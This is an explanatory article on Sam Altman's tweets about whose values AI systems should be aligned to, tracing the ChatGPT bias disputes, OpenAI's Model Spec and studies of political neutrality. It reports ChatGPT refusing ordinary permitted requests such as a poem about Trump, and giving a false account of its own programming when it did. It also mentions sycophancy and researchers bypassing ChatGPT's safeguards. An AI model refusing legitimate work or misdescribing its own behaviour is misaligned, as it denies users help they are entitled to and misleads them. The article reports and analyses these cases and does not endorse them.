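# Sam Altman's tweets on whose values AI systems should be aligned to

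## What Altman wrote, when, and how it has been quoted

In early December 2022, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that he found it interesting to see people start to debate whether powerful AI systems should act "in the way users want" or as their creators intend. He predicted that the question of "whose values we align these systems to" would become "one of the most important debates society ever has". OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November, and the public was just beginning to argue about how it should behave.

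To align an AI system is to make it behave as some person or group intends or values. The term doesn't specify which person or group, and people who work on alignment have often left this open. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the company's aim as artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities, or AGI) that is "aligned with human values" and follows "human intent", but humans disagree about both. Altman's post named two parties who might disagree, the user and the developer. User intent is what the person typing to the system wants, and developer intent is what the company that trains the system plans for it to do and refuse.

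A general explainer on ChatGPT reprinted the two sentences beside another of Altman's posts from the same few days, a reply to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left its board. Musk had said that dangerously strong AI was not far off. Altman agreed, gave a huge cybersecurity risk as his example, and said he thought AGI could arrive within a decade. "Powerful AI systems" therefore probably meant more than the chatbot OpenAI had just released.

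### ChatGPT's first weeks

Altman had announced ChatGPT in a short thread. He wrote that people could talk to the computer and "get what you want, for increasingly complex definitions of 'want'", but warned that this was an early demo with many limitations. Simon Willison, a software developer who reprinted the thread on his weblog for ChatGPT's third anniversary, called the announcement low-key. OpenAI had little reason to expect many users. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, and that the company turned for a while to building expert chatbots for professionals before releasing ChatGPT almost as a last resort. More than a million people tried it within five days. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention.

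OpenAI had made the underlying model in two stages, both of which involved human judgements. In pre-training, a neural network processes an enormous quantity of human writing and learns how likely words are to appear together in a given context. The resulting model can continue almost any text, admirable or vile, but Kahn reported that it was hard to make GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, produce exactly what a user wanted. Fine-tuning narrows the model's behaviour. People hold conversations with the model and grade its answers, then reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, adjusts it towards the kinds of answers that earned good grades. The company chooses the text, hires the graders and tells them what to reward. Somebody also had to decide what counted as toxic, because OpenAI used a contractor whose low-paid workers in Kenya marked passages of toxic, sexual and violent language.

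The model then applies the graders' judgements to requests they never saw, so the outcome is hard to predict even for the people who ran the training. In a later interview that New Atlas excerpted, Altman said the bias he was "most nervous about" was that of the human feedback raters.

After ChatGPT's public launch, some people complained that it was too permissive. In *Whose “Human Values” Will AI Express?*, an essay written a few weeks later, Cambo and O’Sullivan described researchers getting racist and sexist material from ChatGPT, sometimes by only slightly changing a request, and bypassing its safeguards to get advice on committing crimes. dot.LA's *Are ChatGPT and Other AI Apps Politically Biased?* recounted one such test, which The Intercept had reported in December. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT for a computer program to determine whether a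 prisoner should be tortured, and the program answered yes if the prisoner came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. On 4 December the Twitter user spiantado (2022) called ChatGPT impressive but wrote that OpenAI had "not come close to addressing the problem of bias".

Others feared that ChatGPT would refuse too much. In posts on 2, 3 and 4 December, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the pressure to censor AI would be far greater than the pressure to censor social media. He treated "AI safety" and "AI censorship" as the same thing. The weblog Chicago Boyz collected the posts. Reports of one-sided refusals followed. dot.LA cited one in which ChatGPT wrote a story about Joe Biden beating Donald Trump in a presidential race but declined to write the reverse, on the ground that this would be disrespectful. Altman's post named no one, so it is uncertain which exchange he had been reading,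 but both complaints were on Twitter within days of the launch.

### Altman's other posts of the period

Much of what Altman wrote about ChatGPT that winter had little to do with values. In December, The Decoder's *More OpenAI advances to make ChatGPT seem like a "boring toy"* quoted him as saying that OpenAI released its systems early because nobody could get them right with "no contact with reality", and that the company would "try to make our mistakes while the stakes are low". This argument is about how to learn, but it depends on some standard for what counts as a mistake. The people complaining did not share one, and a refusal that Andreessen would have counted as a failure might have pleased Cambo and O'Sullivan.

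Altman's warning against using ChatGPT for important topics, which The Decoder also covered, was about reliability. He also said that what looked to users like censorship was an attempt to stop the system from making up facts. If he was right, some of the refusals that people read as political were meant to keep the system accurate, and choosing different values would not have removed them.

Altman wrote about what users want again in late December. Alex Epstein, who wrote a book defending fossil fuels, had posted on 23 December that ChatGPT now refused to argue for them on the grounds that doing so went against its programming. Altman replied that the refusal was unintended and that "within very wide bounds" OpenAI wanted people to get the behaviour they wanted. The blogger at Chicago Boyz took the phrase about programming as a sign that employees had made the change by hand. The phrase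 is weak evidence of that, because a language model generates statements about its own workings the same way it generates any other text. The blogger also asked ChatGPT Epstein's question a couple of days later and got a decent essay on the benefits of fossil fuels, which would be odd if OpenAI had installed a fixed rule.

The quarrel grew on Wednesday 1 February 2023, when a Twitter user showed that ChatGPT would write a poem about the positive attributes of Biden but not one about Trump. The post drew 29 million views, according to *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (Albergotti, 2023), and Musk called the matter "a serious concern". Altman conceded that week that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias" and asked critics to stop directing hate at individual OpenAI employees. His request was about the treatment of staff, but it also suggests that some critics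 had already decided whose values ChatGPT reflected.

He added on the Wednesday that OpenAI was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users get behaviour that fitted their individual preferences "within broad bounds". This post is more practical than the December remark because it distinguishes the system's default behaviour, when a user has changed no settings and given no special instructions, from what a user may ask for, and it limits both. Altman did not say in the post who would judge neutrality or set the bounds. OpenAI took up that subject in a company post on 16 February, which Fortune (2023) quoted as promising customisation "up to limits defined by society".

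Altman's posts of the weekend of 18 and 19 February were mainly about the pace of change. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools*, reported his view that current tools were not very scary but that potentially scary ones might not be far away, that institutions needed "enough time" to work out what to do, and that regulation would be critical. In the part of the thread that touches on values, Altman wrote that our grandchildren will understand that "we did horrible things we don't yet understand", and he described moral progress as a joint project across generations. That belief is a reason to hesitate before fixing the values of 2023, no matter whose they are, in a system that many people will rely on, though Altman did not draw that connection himself.

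### Two questions in one remark

The December post combines two separable questions. Its first sentence is about whom the system should obey in a conversation when the user wants one thing and the developer intends another. Its second is about the source of the values that shape the system for everybody, through its default behaviour and its hard bounds, which are the limits no user can switch off.

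Many people would say that the system should obey a user who asks for a poem in praise of Trump, since the poem harms nobody and the user knows what it is. That doesn't settle how ChatGPT should describe Trump to a schoolchild who asks, with no instructions about tone, what sort of president he was. Nor does it mean that the system should write a poem accusing a real politician of invented crimes. Those answers need a standard, and the wishes of the user who wanted the flattering poem don't provide one for other users.

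The separation works in the other direction too. A person could believe that the developer's rules should always override the user's request, because the company is responsible for what its product does, but that the company shouldn't write those rules alone. That person would want public input on the rules, through some process in which people outside the company help set defaults and hard bounds.

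Altman's contrast between what users want and what creators intend also leaves out cases like the poem, because by Albergotti's account the refusal to write it reflected neither. OpenAI's researchers had already noticed "refusals" that should have been answers, and his sources told him that the company had never created a rule or training aimed at avoiding Trump. He suggested that graders had marked down inflammatory answers, and that the model had come to associate Trump with such answers, without anyone intending it, because so much inflammatory writing online concerns him. This is conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same article that the graders judged only how good the answers sounded. Albergotti also quoted the commentator Alexander Zubatov, who disagreed and thought that some of the disclaimers looked "hard coded". If Albergotti's conjecture is even roughly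 right, then to get the poem written OpenAI would have had to decide whose intentions should prevail and also find a way to make the model follow them.

In the interview that New Atlas excerpted, Altman offered a reason why people keep arguing about AI values even when users can get what they ask for. Most people, he thought, want a model trained to match the worldview they already hold, and the dispute is "really about regulating other people's speech". He compared it with arguments over Facebook, where people say they can handle anything in their own feed but worry about what the company shows everyone else. By his account, letting each user decide would not address the main worry, which is what other people see.

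### Earlier statements and later quotation

Altman described himself as watching a debate that other people had begun, and philosophers had set out its terms well before ChatGPT. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Like Altman, he did not specify who "we" were. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He considered aligning AI systems to a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, among other things, and found each of these incomplete.

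Gabriel argued that an AI system that faithfully served everyone's interests could still act wrongly. For example, punishing an innocent scapegoat might serve a society's collective interest by averting a riot, but it would still be wrong. He next considered aligning AI with values, so that the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". He argued that this does not depend on there being objective moral facts. Shared ideals play an important part in social life, so it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs whether or not such facts exist. This leaves open which community to choose and what to do about its dissenters. Under his scheme, users' wishes and creators' intentions are both among the targets he thought insufficient.

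The distinction between obedience and values also has a precedent. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi observed that most technical work on alignment imagined one person and one AI agent. They called for attention to "social value alignment" as well, meaning the alignment of systems with a range of voices and perspectives. This academic question became a product decision when a chatbot gained a million users in its first week, and Altman's remark is better evidence of that change than of a new idea.

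Few writers seem to have quoted this tweet. The explainer that reprinted it put it at the end of a passage on how near human-level AI might be, and did not discuss it. Journalists who covered the bias dispute often quoted Altman, but they chose posts in which he promised or admitted something. Albergotti quoted his post on neutral defaults, and dot.LA quoted the one on shortcomings. Within weeks of the launch, Cambo and O'Sullivan asked almost the same question as Altman, and also asked who gets to decide the answer. They too quoted a different phrase, about AI that "needs to do whatever i ask", and they doubted that OpenAI would put the public interest ahead of paying customers.

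Researchers have kept asking whose values AI systems reflect, usually about a specific part of the system. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) examines this question for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user types anything. It argues that these prompts reflect the preferences of the people who write them, and that developers have not tested them with users and others whom the prompts affect. Outsiders often cannot read the prompts, which makes it hard for them to find out whose values the prompts contain.

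## The case for letting users decide within limits

Altman gave his own answer a few weeks after the December post. In a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, he said that society would have to agree on laws about "what an AGI can never do". Within those very broad, absolute rules, people could have systems that behaved quite differently. One person could choose a model that never offended anybody, and another could choose an "edgier" model that sometimes said uncomfortable things.

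Altman expected customisation to go further eventually. A user would write a few pages about their values and how they wanted the AI to behave, and the system would follow what they wrote. He thought language models made this feasible because people can describe values to them in ordinary words, though he admitted it did not work perfectly yet. "It should be your AI", he said, and he much preferred this to a single system whose rules came from one technology company.

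Altman said society had decided that free speech is not quite absolute and would probably decide the same about language models. But people disagree about which legal speech is distasteful, and he wanted to leave those judgements to individual users and groups. Governments would set wide bounds without dictating every rule. He also hoped for several AGIs with different viewpoints, so that nobody became too powerful. He was still arguing against a single superintelligence in late 2026, in an interview with the Stripe co-founder John Collison that Parekh (2026) recommended in *AI*.

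### OpenAI's post of February 2023

On 16 February 2023 OpenAI set out a similar plan in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* It accepted that many complaints about biased and offensive answers were valid. It explained where ChatGPT's behaviour came from, and compared the process more to training a dog than to ordinary programming. It said that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of OpenAI's intent to produce a safe and useful tool, and sometimes of the user's intent to get a helpful answer.

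OpenAI could not foresee every request, so it gave its graders, called reviewers, guidelines for a few categories. These ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to more general ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Staff met the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. The company also published the section on politics, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. It wrote that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features".

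With that phrase, OpenAI accepted that a lopsided answer was a fault it should fix. The commitment is useful, but reviewers who follow an even-handed rule must still decide which topics are controversial. Alex Epstein, for example, asked for an argument in favour of fossil fuels. A reviewer who saw that argument as one side of a live debate would reward a different answer from a reviewer who saw it as misinformation, and both could believe they were following the guidelines. OpenAI recognised some of this risk. It promised clearer instructions about controversial figures and themes, and it was working on a way to publish demographic information about the reviewers as a group, since their backgrounds might also cause bias.

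The rest of the post was about the future and named three "building blocks", one of which was better default behaviour. OpenAI wanted as many users as possible to find ChatGPT useful without adjusting it and to feel that it respected their values. ChatGPT was refusing some requests it should have answered and answering some it should have refused, and the company thought it could reduce both errors.

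Another part of OpenAI's plan was to let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds". The company was developing an upgrade that would let each user customise ChatGPT up to "limits defined by society". It acknowledged that this would mean allowing answers that other people, "ourselves included", might strongly disagree with.

OpenAI's remaining proposal was public input on defaults and hard bounds. It wrote that people who use or are affected by these systems should be able to influence the rules, and that many of the decisions should be made collectively. It had begun seeking outside input through red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave, and through a request for comments on AI in education. It was also piloting ways to ask the public about system behaviour and considering outside audits.

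OpenAI said there would always be some bounds on customisation, because allowing it without limit would risk helping malicious users and creating "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts or their own interests, and a system that adopts whatever values its user describes is prone to it. But OpenAI also said that if it tried to set all the bounds alone, or built a single system for everyone, it would break a promise in its Charter, the company's statement of principles, to "avoid undue concentration of power".

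### The argument and the premise it needs

The case starts from disagreement among ChatGPT users about religion, politics, sex and manners. Any single setting will leave many of them with a system that offends or lectures them. A compromise may not help, because a model halfway between what a devout user and an irreverent one want may suit neither. If OpenAI chooses a setting for everyone, its staff impose their judgement on a very large number of people who never gave them that authority and cannot vote them out. Letting users choose for themselves allows people with different values to use the same product without anyone having to settle who is right.

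*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it writes rules for its models, argues that even a very intelligent model would not necessarily work out the right values by itself. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are objective standards of success, but it does not by itself determine which trade-offs to make in ethics. The document adds that if OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

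OpenAI illustrated the alternative with a user who asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention the industry's heavy regulation, without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Many people, presumably including some at OpenAI, think selling tobacco is wrong, but on this view their opinion is no reason to give an adult a worse plan for a legal business.

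The argument also depends on the assumption that a user's choice mostly affects that user. This is reasonable when someone asks for a blunter tone or a rude joke. It is less reasonable when someone asks for a hundred fake product reviews, and in such cases the hard bounds have to protect other people.

But the argument doesn't establish where those bounds should be. People who disagree about values also disagree about what counts as harm and how much of it a free society should tolerate. If OpenAI has no mandate to choose a user's values, it is hard to see how it has one to choose the limits. "Limits defined by society" is only a partial answer. Altman clearly had law in mind when he spoke to Loizos, but laws differ between countries, and few of them in early 2023 dealt with what a language model may write. A company with a product on the market still had to decide what the law left open.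 OpenAI's case therefore depends on public input. Without it, the company decides how much freedom users have, which is close to the arrangement Altman said he wanted to avoid.

### The Model Spec's order of authority

OpenAI later turned the answer into a working rule in its Model Spec, a public document first issued in 2024 on how its models are meant to behave. Its central "chain of command" ranks instructions by source so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within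 those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds applications on its models, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot, whereas the "creators" in Altman's December post were companies like OpenAI itself.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The levels below follow the wording of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025).

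| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules, and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Customers who build applications, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system rules; developers can also change the defaults |
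| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; users and developers can change the defaults by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec on matters such as style | Any higher level, or merely the context |

For each request, the model is supposed to collect every instruction that might be relevant, then discard any that conflict with higher-level instructions, have been replaced by a later instruction at the same level, or seem to be mistakes. An adult might, for example, ask ChatGPT for a poem praising Donald Trump, the request that caused so much trouble in February 2023.

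Root rules come first. Most of them are prohibitions, such as those on helping to cause catastrophes or physical injury, or on breaking the law. Writing one admiring poem violates none of these. The Spec also rules out using the models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life, which might cover thousands of such poems posted under false names. At the system level, OpenAI can vary the rules with the product or the user's age, but it has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation may have no developer instructions. If the same person typed the request into a shop's chatbot that had been told to avoid politics, the shop's instruction would prevail.

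Under OpenAI's Model Spec, objectivity is a user-level default, which a user can override only explicitly. A request for a poem in praise of someone is explicit, so the model should write the poem. A schoolchild who asks what sort of president Trump was has given no such instruction, so the default still applies. The same would hold for Joe Biden. OpenAI says that its released models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects.

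Under the chain of command, users get what they ask for unless a higher level forbids it, which is quite a precise answer to the first part of Altman's December remark, about users and creators. OpenAI also tries to keep the higher levels small. It reserves root rules for cases where it thinks they are necessary for nearly everyone, and it gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business to competitors.

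Users can also want contradictory things. Someone may want to send an angry email now and regret it tomorrow. In new guidance from the October 2026 edition, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI writes that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Iason Gabriel distinguished a person's instructions from their interests in 2020, and OpenAI lets the model speak up for the user's interests but leaves the decision with the user.

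The second part of the remark, about whose values shape the system for everybody, differs because OpenAI writes the root rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI placed these rules above its own system messages in September 2025, when the two had previously ranked equally, so it cannot override a root rule during a conversation. It can still change the rule by publishing a new edition of the Spec, which it revised at least five times between that September and the end of October 2026.

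### From Davos to the "moral police"

Altman made the same case to Axios at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He said that the makers of AI tools would have to be somewhat uncomfortable with some of the ways people used them, and that a system's answers might vary with a user's values and country. As an example of a limit, he said that a system should not go along with a country that wanted gay people killed, but that there were probably other national values he did not share that it should accommodate.

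National settings extend the proposal in a way the argument from disagreement doesn't obviously support. A user's setting applies to the person who chose it, but a national setting also applies to citizens who reject it, and they may have had no more say in it than they had in OpenAI's rules.

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. After many people objected, he replied on X that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). By saying "elected", he restated the claim that a company has no mandate to choose people's values for them. He added that OpenAI would still prohibit things that harm other people, and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. He compared the plan to the age limits that society places on R-rated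 films. The comparison fits the idea of limits defined by society, except that studios do not rate their own films, whereas OpenAI was going to decide for itself what adults could ask for.

Less than two weeks later, on 27 October, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI said the section discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. Adults cannot switch it off, even if they want that kind of companion, so at least one hard bound protects users from their own choices. A defender of Altman's position could plausibly reply that dependence weakens a person's ability to choose, which is a reason for a policy based on choice to guard against it. But that reply relies on a contested view of what is good for people, which OpenAI adopted on their behalf.

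OpenAI missed the December date for allowing erotica and then postponed the feature again, saying other upgrades had higher priority, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026 it shelved the "adult mode" indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had all objected, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times. OpenAI itself said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

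Caution about harm is compatible with Altman's promise, and the evidence on attachment to chatbots was limited enough to justify some delay. But written erotica for adults is legal in the United States and many other countries, so this limit was stricter than the law. The people who reportedly pressed for the limit worked for OpenAI, advised it or had invested in it. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic material, according to the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

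## Objections to Altman's answer

Altman's plan lets users change how an AI system behaves, but users who change nothing get the default. The earliest critics said that OpenAI had already built its own politics into that default. Others doubted that "whose values?" was the right question, arguing that it suited a company with a product to sell and assumed a degree of control over AI systems that developers might not have.

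### The dispute over "woke" AI

On 16 December 2022 Musk tweeted that the danger of training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was "deadly". ("Woke" is a mostly hostile word for left-wing attitudes, especially on race and gender.) Journalists disagreed about whom he was answering. Prakash called the tweet a response to Altman in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (2023). A month later, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (2023), Prakash identified Altman's post as a complaint that people coaxed racist and sexist answers out of ChatGPT and then took offence at them. But according to gHacks' *Elon Musk works on a ChatGPT rival because it's "too woke"*, Musk was answering a Twitter user who had asked Altman for an optional version of GPT without its "woke settings".

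Musk was probably answering the user. gHacks quoted the user's request, and Fortune, which had published both of Prakash's articles, later printed the same account as gHacks in Mollman's (2023) *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*. If the user had written underneath Altman's complaint, a reporter could easily have mistaken Musk's tweet for a reply to Altman.

The user had asked for a setting that people could choose, which was roughly what Altman was proposing. Musk's objection went further, because if OpenAI trains ChatGPT to mislead people by default, an optional alternative does nothing for those who never select it. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* recounted that he reacted the same way to Alex Epstein's complaint about fossil fuels, warning of "great danger in training an AI to lie". Musk did not hold this view at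 first. In the first days after the launch he called ChatGPT "scary good" and, Fortune reported, complained that the news media were neglecting it because it was "not a far left cause".

The investor David Sacks, a long-time associate of Musk, took up the complaint in February 2023. *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On 'Woke' ChatGPT* quoted him as seeing "mounting evidence" that OpenAI's safety layer was "very biased". He added that anyone who had disliked content moderation under Twitter's former managers should "wait until the AI does it". A biased chatbot could affect what people read and write before there is any post for a moderator to act on.

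The best-known evidence was the pair of requests for poems about Trump and Biden. ChatGPT declined to write the Trump poem, saying it was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content, according to USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), yet it praised Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". The refusal itself was not a lie, but the explanation misdescribed how ChatGPT behaved, so Musk's word "lie" had some basis. Other people found similar pairs. The Daily Beast described one in which ChatGPT would not write a song celebrating the Republican senator Ted Cruz but would write one for Fidel Castro.

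Albergotti pointed out that conservatives suspected OpenAI's employees of deliberately installing refusals on political subjects, and separately alleged that the answers ChatGPT did give leaned left. The evidence that its answers leaned left was much stronger than the evidence that employees had acted deliberately. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, more or less said so a few weeks after the poems. "We made a mistake", he told The Information, adding that OpenAI had been too slow to let users customise the chatbot. In a longer extract in Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'*, he said that the system "did not reflect the values we intended". He wanted a default personality that "treats all sides equally", but found it hard to say exactly what that meant in practice.

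Brockman therefore conceded that ChatGPT leaned left but denied that OpenAI had intended it. The history of Musk's own chatbot gives his denial some support. In November 2023 Musk introduced Grok, built by his company xAI, as "based", a slang term that conservatives use as the opposite of "woke". The following month the psychologist Jordan Peterson, a prominent conservative, complained that Grok was "almost as woke" as ChatGPT. Peterson blamed the academic writing in the training data. Musk blamed an internet "overrun with woke nonsense" and promised that Grok would improve, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience* reported. If training on internet text could make Grok lean left against its owner's wishes, then ChatGPT's lean is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff wanted. The comparison doesn't clear them entirely, because they also wrote the guidelines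 for the people who graded ChatGPT's answers.

Jonathan Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League, thought that giving people a choice of chatbots with rival politics would be "bad for all users". According to *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’* (Daniel, 2023), he feared that people would sort themselves into political echo chambers, as they had with social media and television news. Albergotti heard a similar concern from people at OpenAI about a chatbot that would adapt to each user's politics. This concern applies to Altman's plan as well as to Musk's, since people who can choose an AI's values will often choose values they already hold.

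In January 2026, after reports linking ChatGPT to suicides, Musk urged people not to let their loved ones use it. Altman replied that Musk was inconsistent, sometimes calling ChatGPT too restrictive and sometimes too lax, according to SFist's *The Sam Altman Elon Musk Feud Had Another Public Escalation Today* (2026). But the two complaints are compatible, because a person can want fewer limits on political argument and more protection for users in a crisis. That person would be disputing where OpenAI puts the limits.

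### How neutral the defaults are

Altman and Brockman both promised a more neutral default, and several groups have since tried to test whether ChatGPT has one. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte asked ChatGPT to agree or disagree with 630 political statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz, and from German and Dutch websites that match voters to parties. ChatGPT's answers were pro-environmental and left-libertarian, and closest to the positions of the Green parties in both countries. Within a year, The Decoder cautioned that this result might be out of date because OpenAI kept changing the model, and that different users could get different answers to the same question.

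OpenAI also criticized such tests on the grounds that few people use ChatGPT to fill in questionnaires. It described its own alternative in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025. Its researchers wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from heated liberal to heated conservative. On the US border with Mexico, for example, one version accused the government of letting children die, and another said that the country was "being invaded". A neutral version asked what role the border played in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

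The researchers then looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question on which there are several legitimate views
- refusing a political request without a valid reason

GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's models, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 meant very biased. The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Unjustified refusals, the fault in the Trump case, had become rare. Most of the remaining bias appeared when a question was emotionally charged, and charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

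These results suggest progress on the faults that OpenAI chose to measure. But OpenAI also wrote the questions, the standard of objectivity and the sample answers, and the grader was one of the models under test. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses shows signs of political bias is less impressive than it sounds, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Edwards (2025) objected in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that OpenAI's stated goal of objectivity did not match what it had tested. Several of the five faults do concern how a model talks to users more than whether it is accurate. A model could avoid sounding opinionated but still select facts one-sidedly, and probably only the item on coverage would detect this.

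Outside OpenAI, Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reported that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. The researchers also found that many models, when prompted, could produce more neutral answers, which more users trusted. The study came out before GPT-5, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's later figures. It also measured perception, and readers may see a slant in a correct answer. Still, Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to report a left-leaning slant, so their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as conservative grievance.

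Even a grader with no stake in the result needs a definition of fairness. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tests models with paired requests that approach the same subject from opposing political sides, much as Twitter users did with the two poems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5 in place of Claude. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one of the answers was polite and neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter standard is closer to what conservatives wanted in 2023, because they were complaining about requests that ChatGPT would not carry out.

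The US government adopted its own definition of neutrality in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It made ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking" conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In the order Trump also condemned diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so his administration was taking a side in a political dispute while demanding neutrality from its suppliers. The order covers only federal purchases and allows partisan answers when a user requests them, which fits Altman's idea of user choice. But a company that sells nearly the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust the default for all its customers.

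Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar when Trump signed the order, but had left that post by May 2026, when he told a Politico podcast that an AI taught to lie "can lie to us about what it's doing", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* reported. He was suggesting that dishonesty about politics could spread to a model's reports of its own actions. That would be a serious danger, but the argument works only if the training teaches deception, which is a different fault from an unintended one-sided emphasis.

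Altman's defenders can accept that no default is perfectly neutral. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed in the USA Today article that perfect neutrality was impossible, and argued only that OpenAI had "overcorrected" to the left. A company can reduce a political lean even if it can't eliminate it, and users can ask for something else. It is less clear how much users can change. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that the company's personalisation settings adjust tone and presentation but "don't change the facts". That limit is sensible, but OpenAI's training still determines which facts ChatGPT presents, and in what proportion, to a user who hasn't asked for a particular slant.

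### The product and the question

Jessica Dai, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), an essay in The Gradient, that companies that spoke of saving humanity from dangerous AI were mostly solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

Dai began with the researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, under which an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what a human wants it to do. This makes alignment easier to work on, but it assumes that the human's intent is known, clear and uncontested. It also offers no protection against a user who means harm. Companies apply this idea by building a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and using it to improve the original system. With enough comparisons, the preference model may learn a good general account of what people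 want, if a single such account exists. If people disagree about values, it produces something like an average of their values.

An average is often good enough for a product. Dai compared the method to a focus group and thought "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty", the values OpenAI and Anthropic used, were reasonable aims for a chatbot. But the method rewards answers that sound good, and a model can learn to avoid slurs while keeping the stereotypes behind them. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student whose name began with M, both described a shy, studious girl named Mei.

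Dai also expected commercial pressure to weaken the limits. Social media companies tend towards minimal moderation because revenue shapes their rules, and a company selling a general-purpose model has a similar reason to restrict it as little as possible. On this view, OpenAI's plan for minimal guidelines that users could customise was also the plan most likely to suit its business.

That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. If a charity ran ChatGPT, its users would disagree just as much about religion and politics, and it would have no better mandate to settle those disagreements for them. Dai allowed that most people at OpenAI were not there only for the money, and that companies might manage to both sell products and prevent long-term harm. The essay claimed that their incentives made this unlikely.

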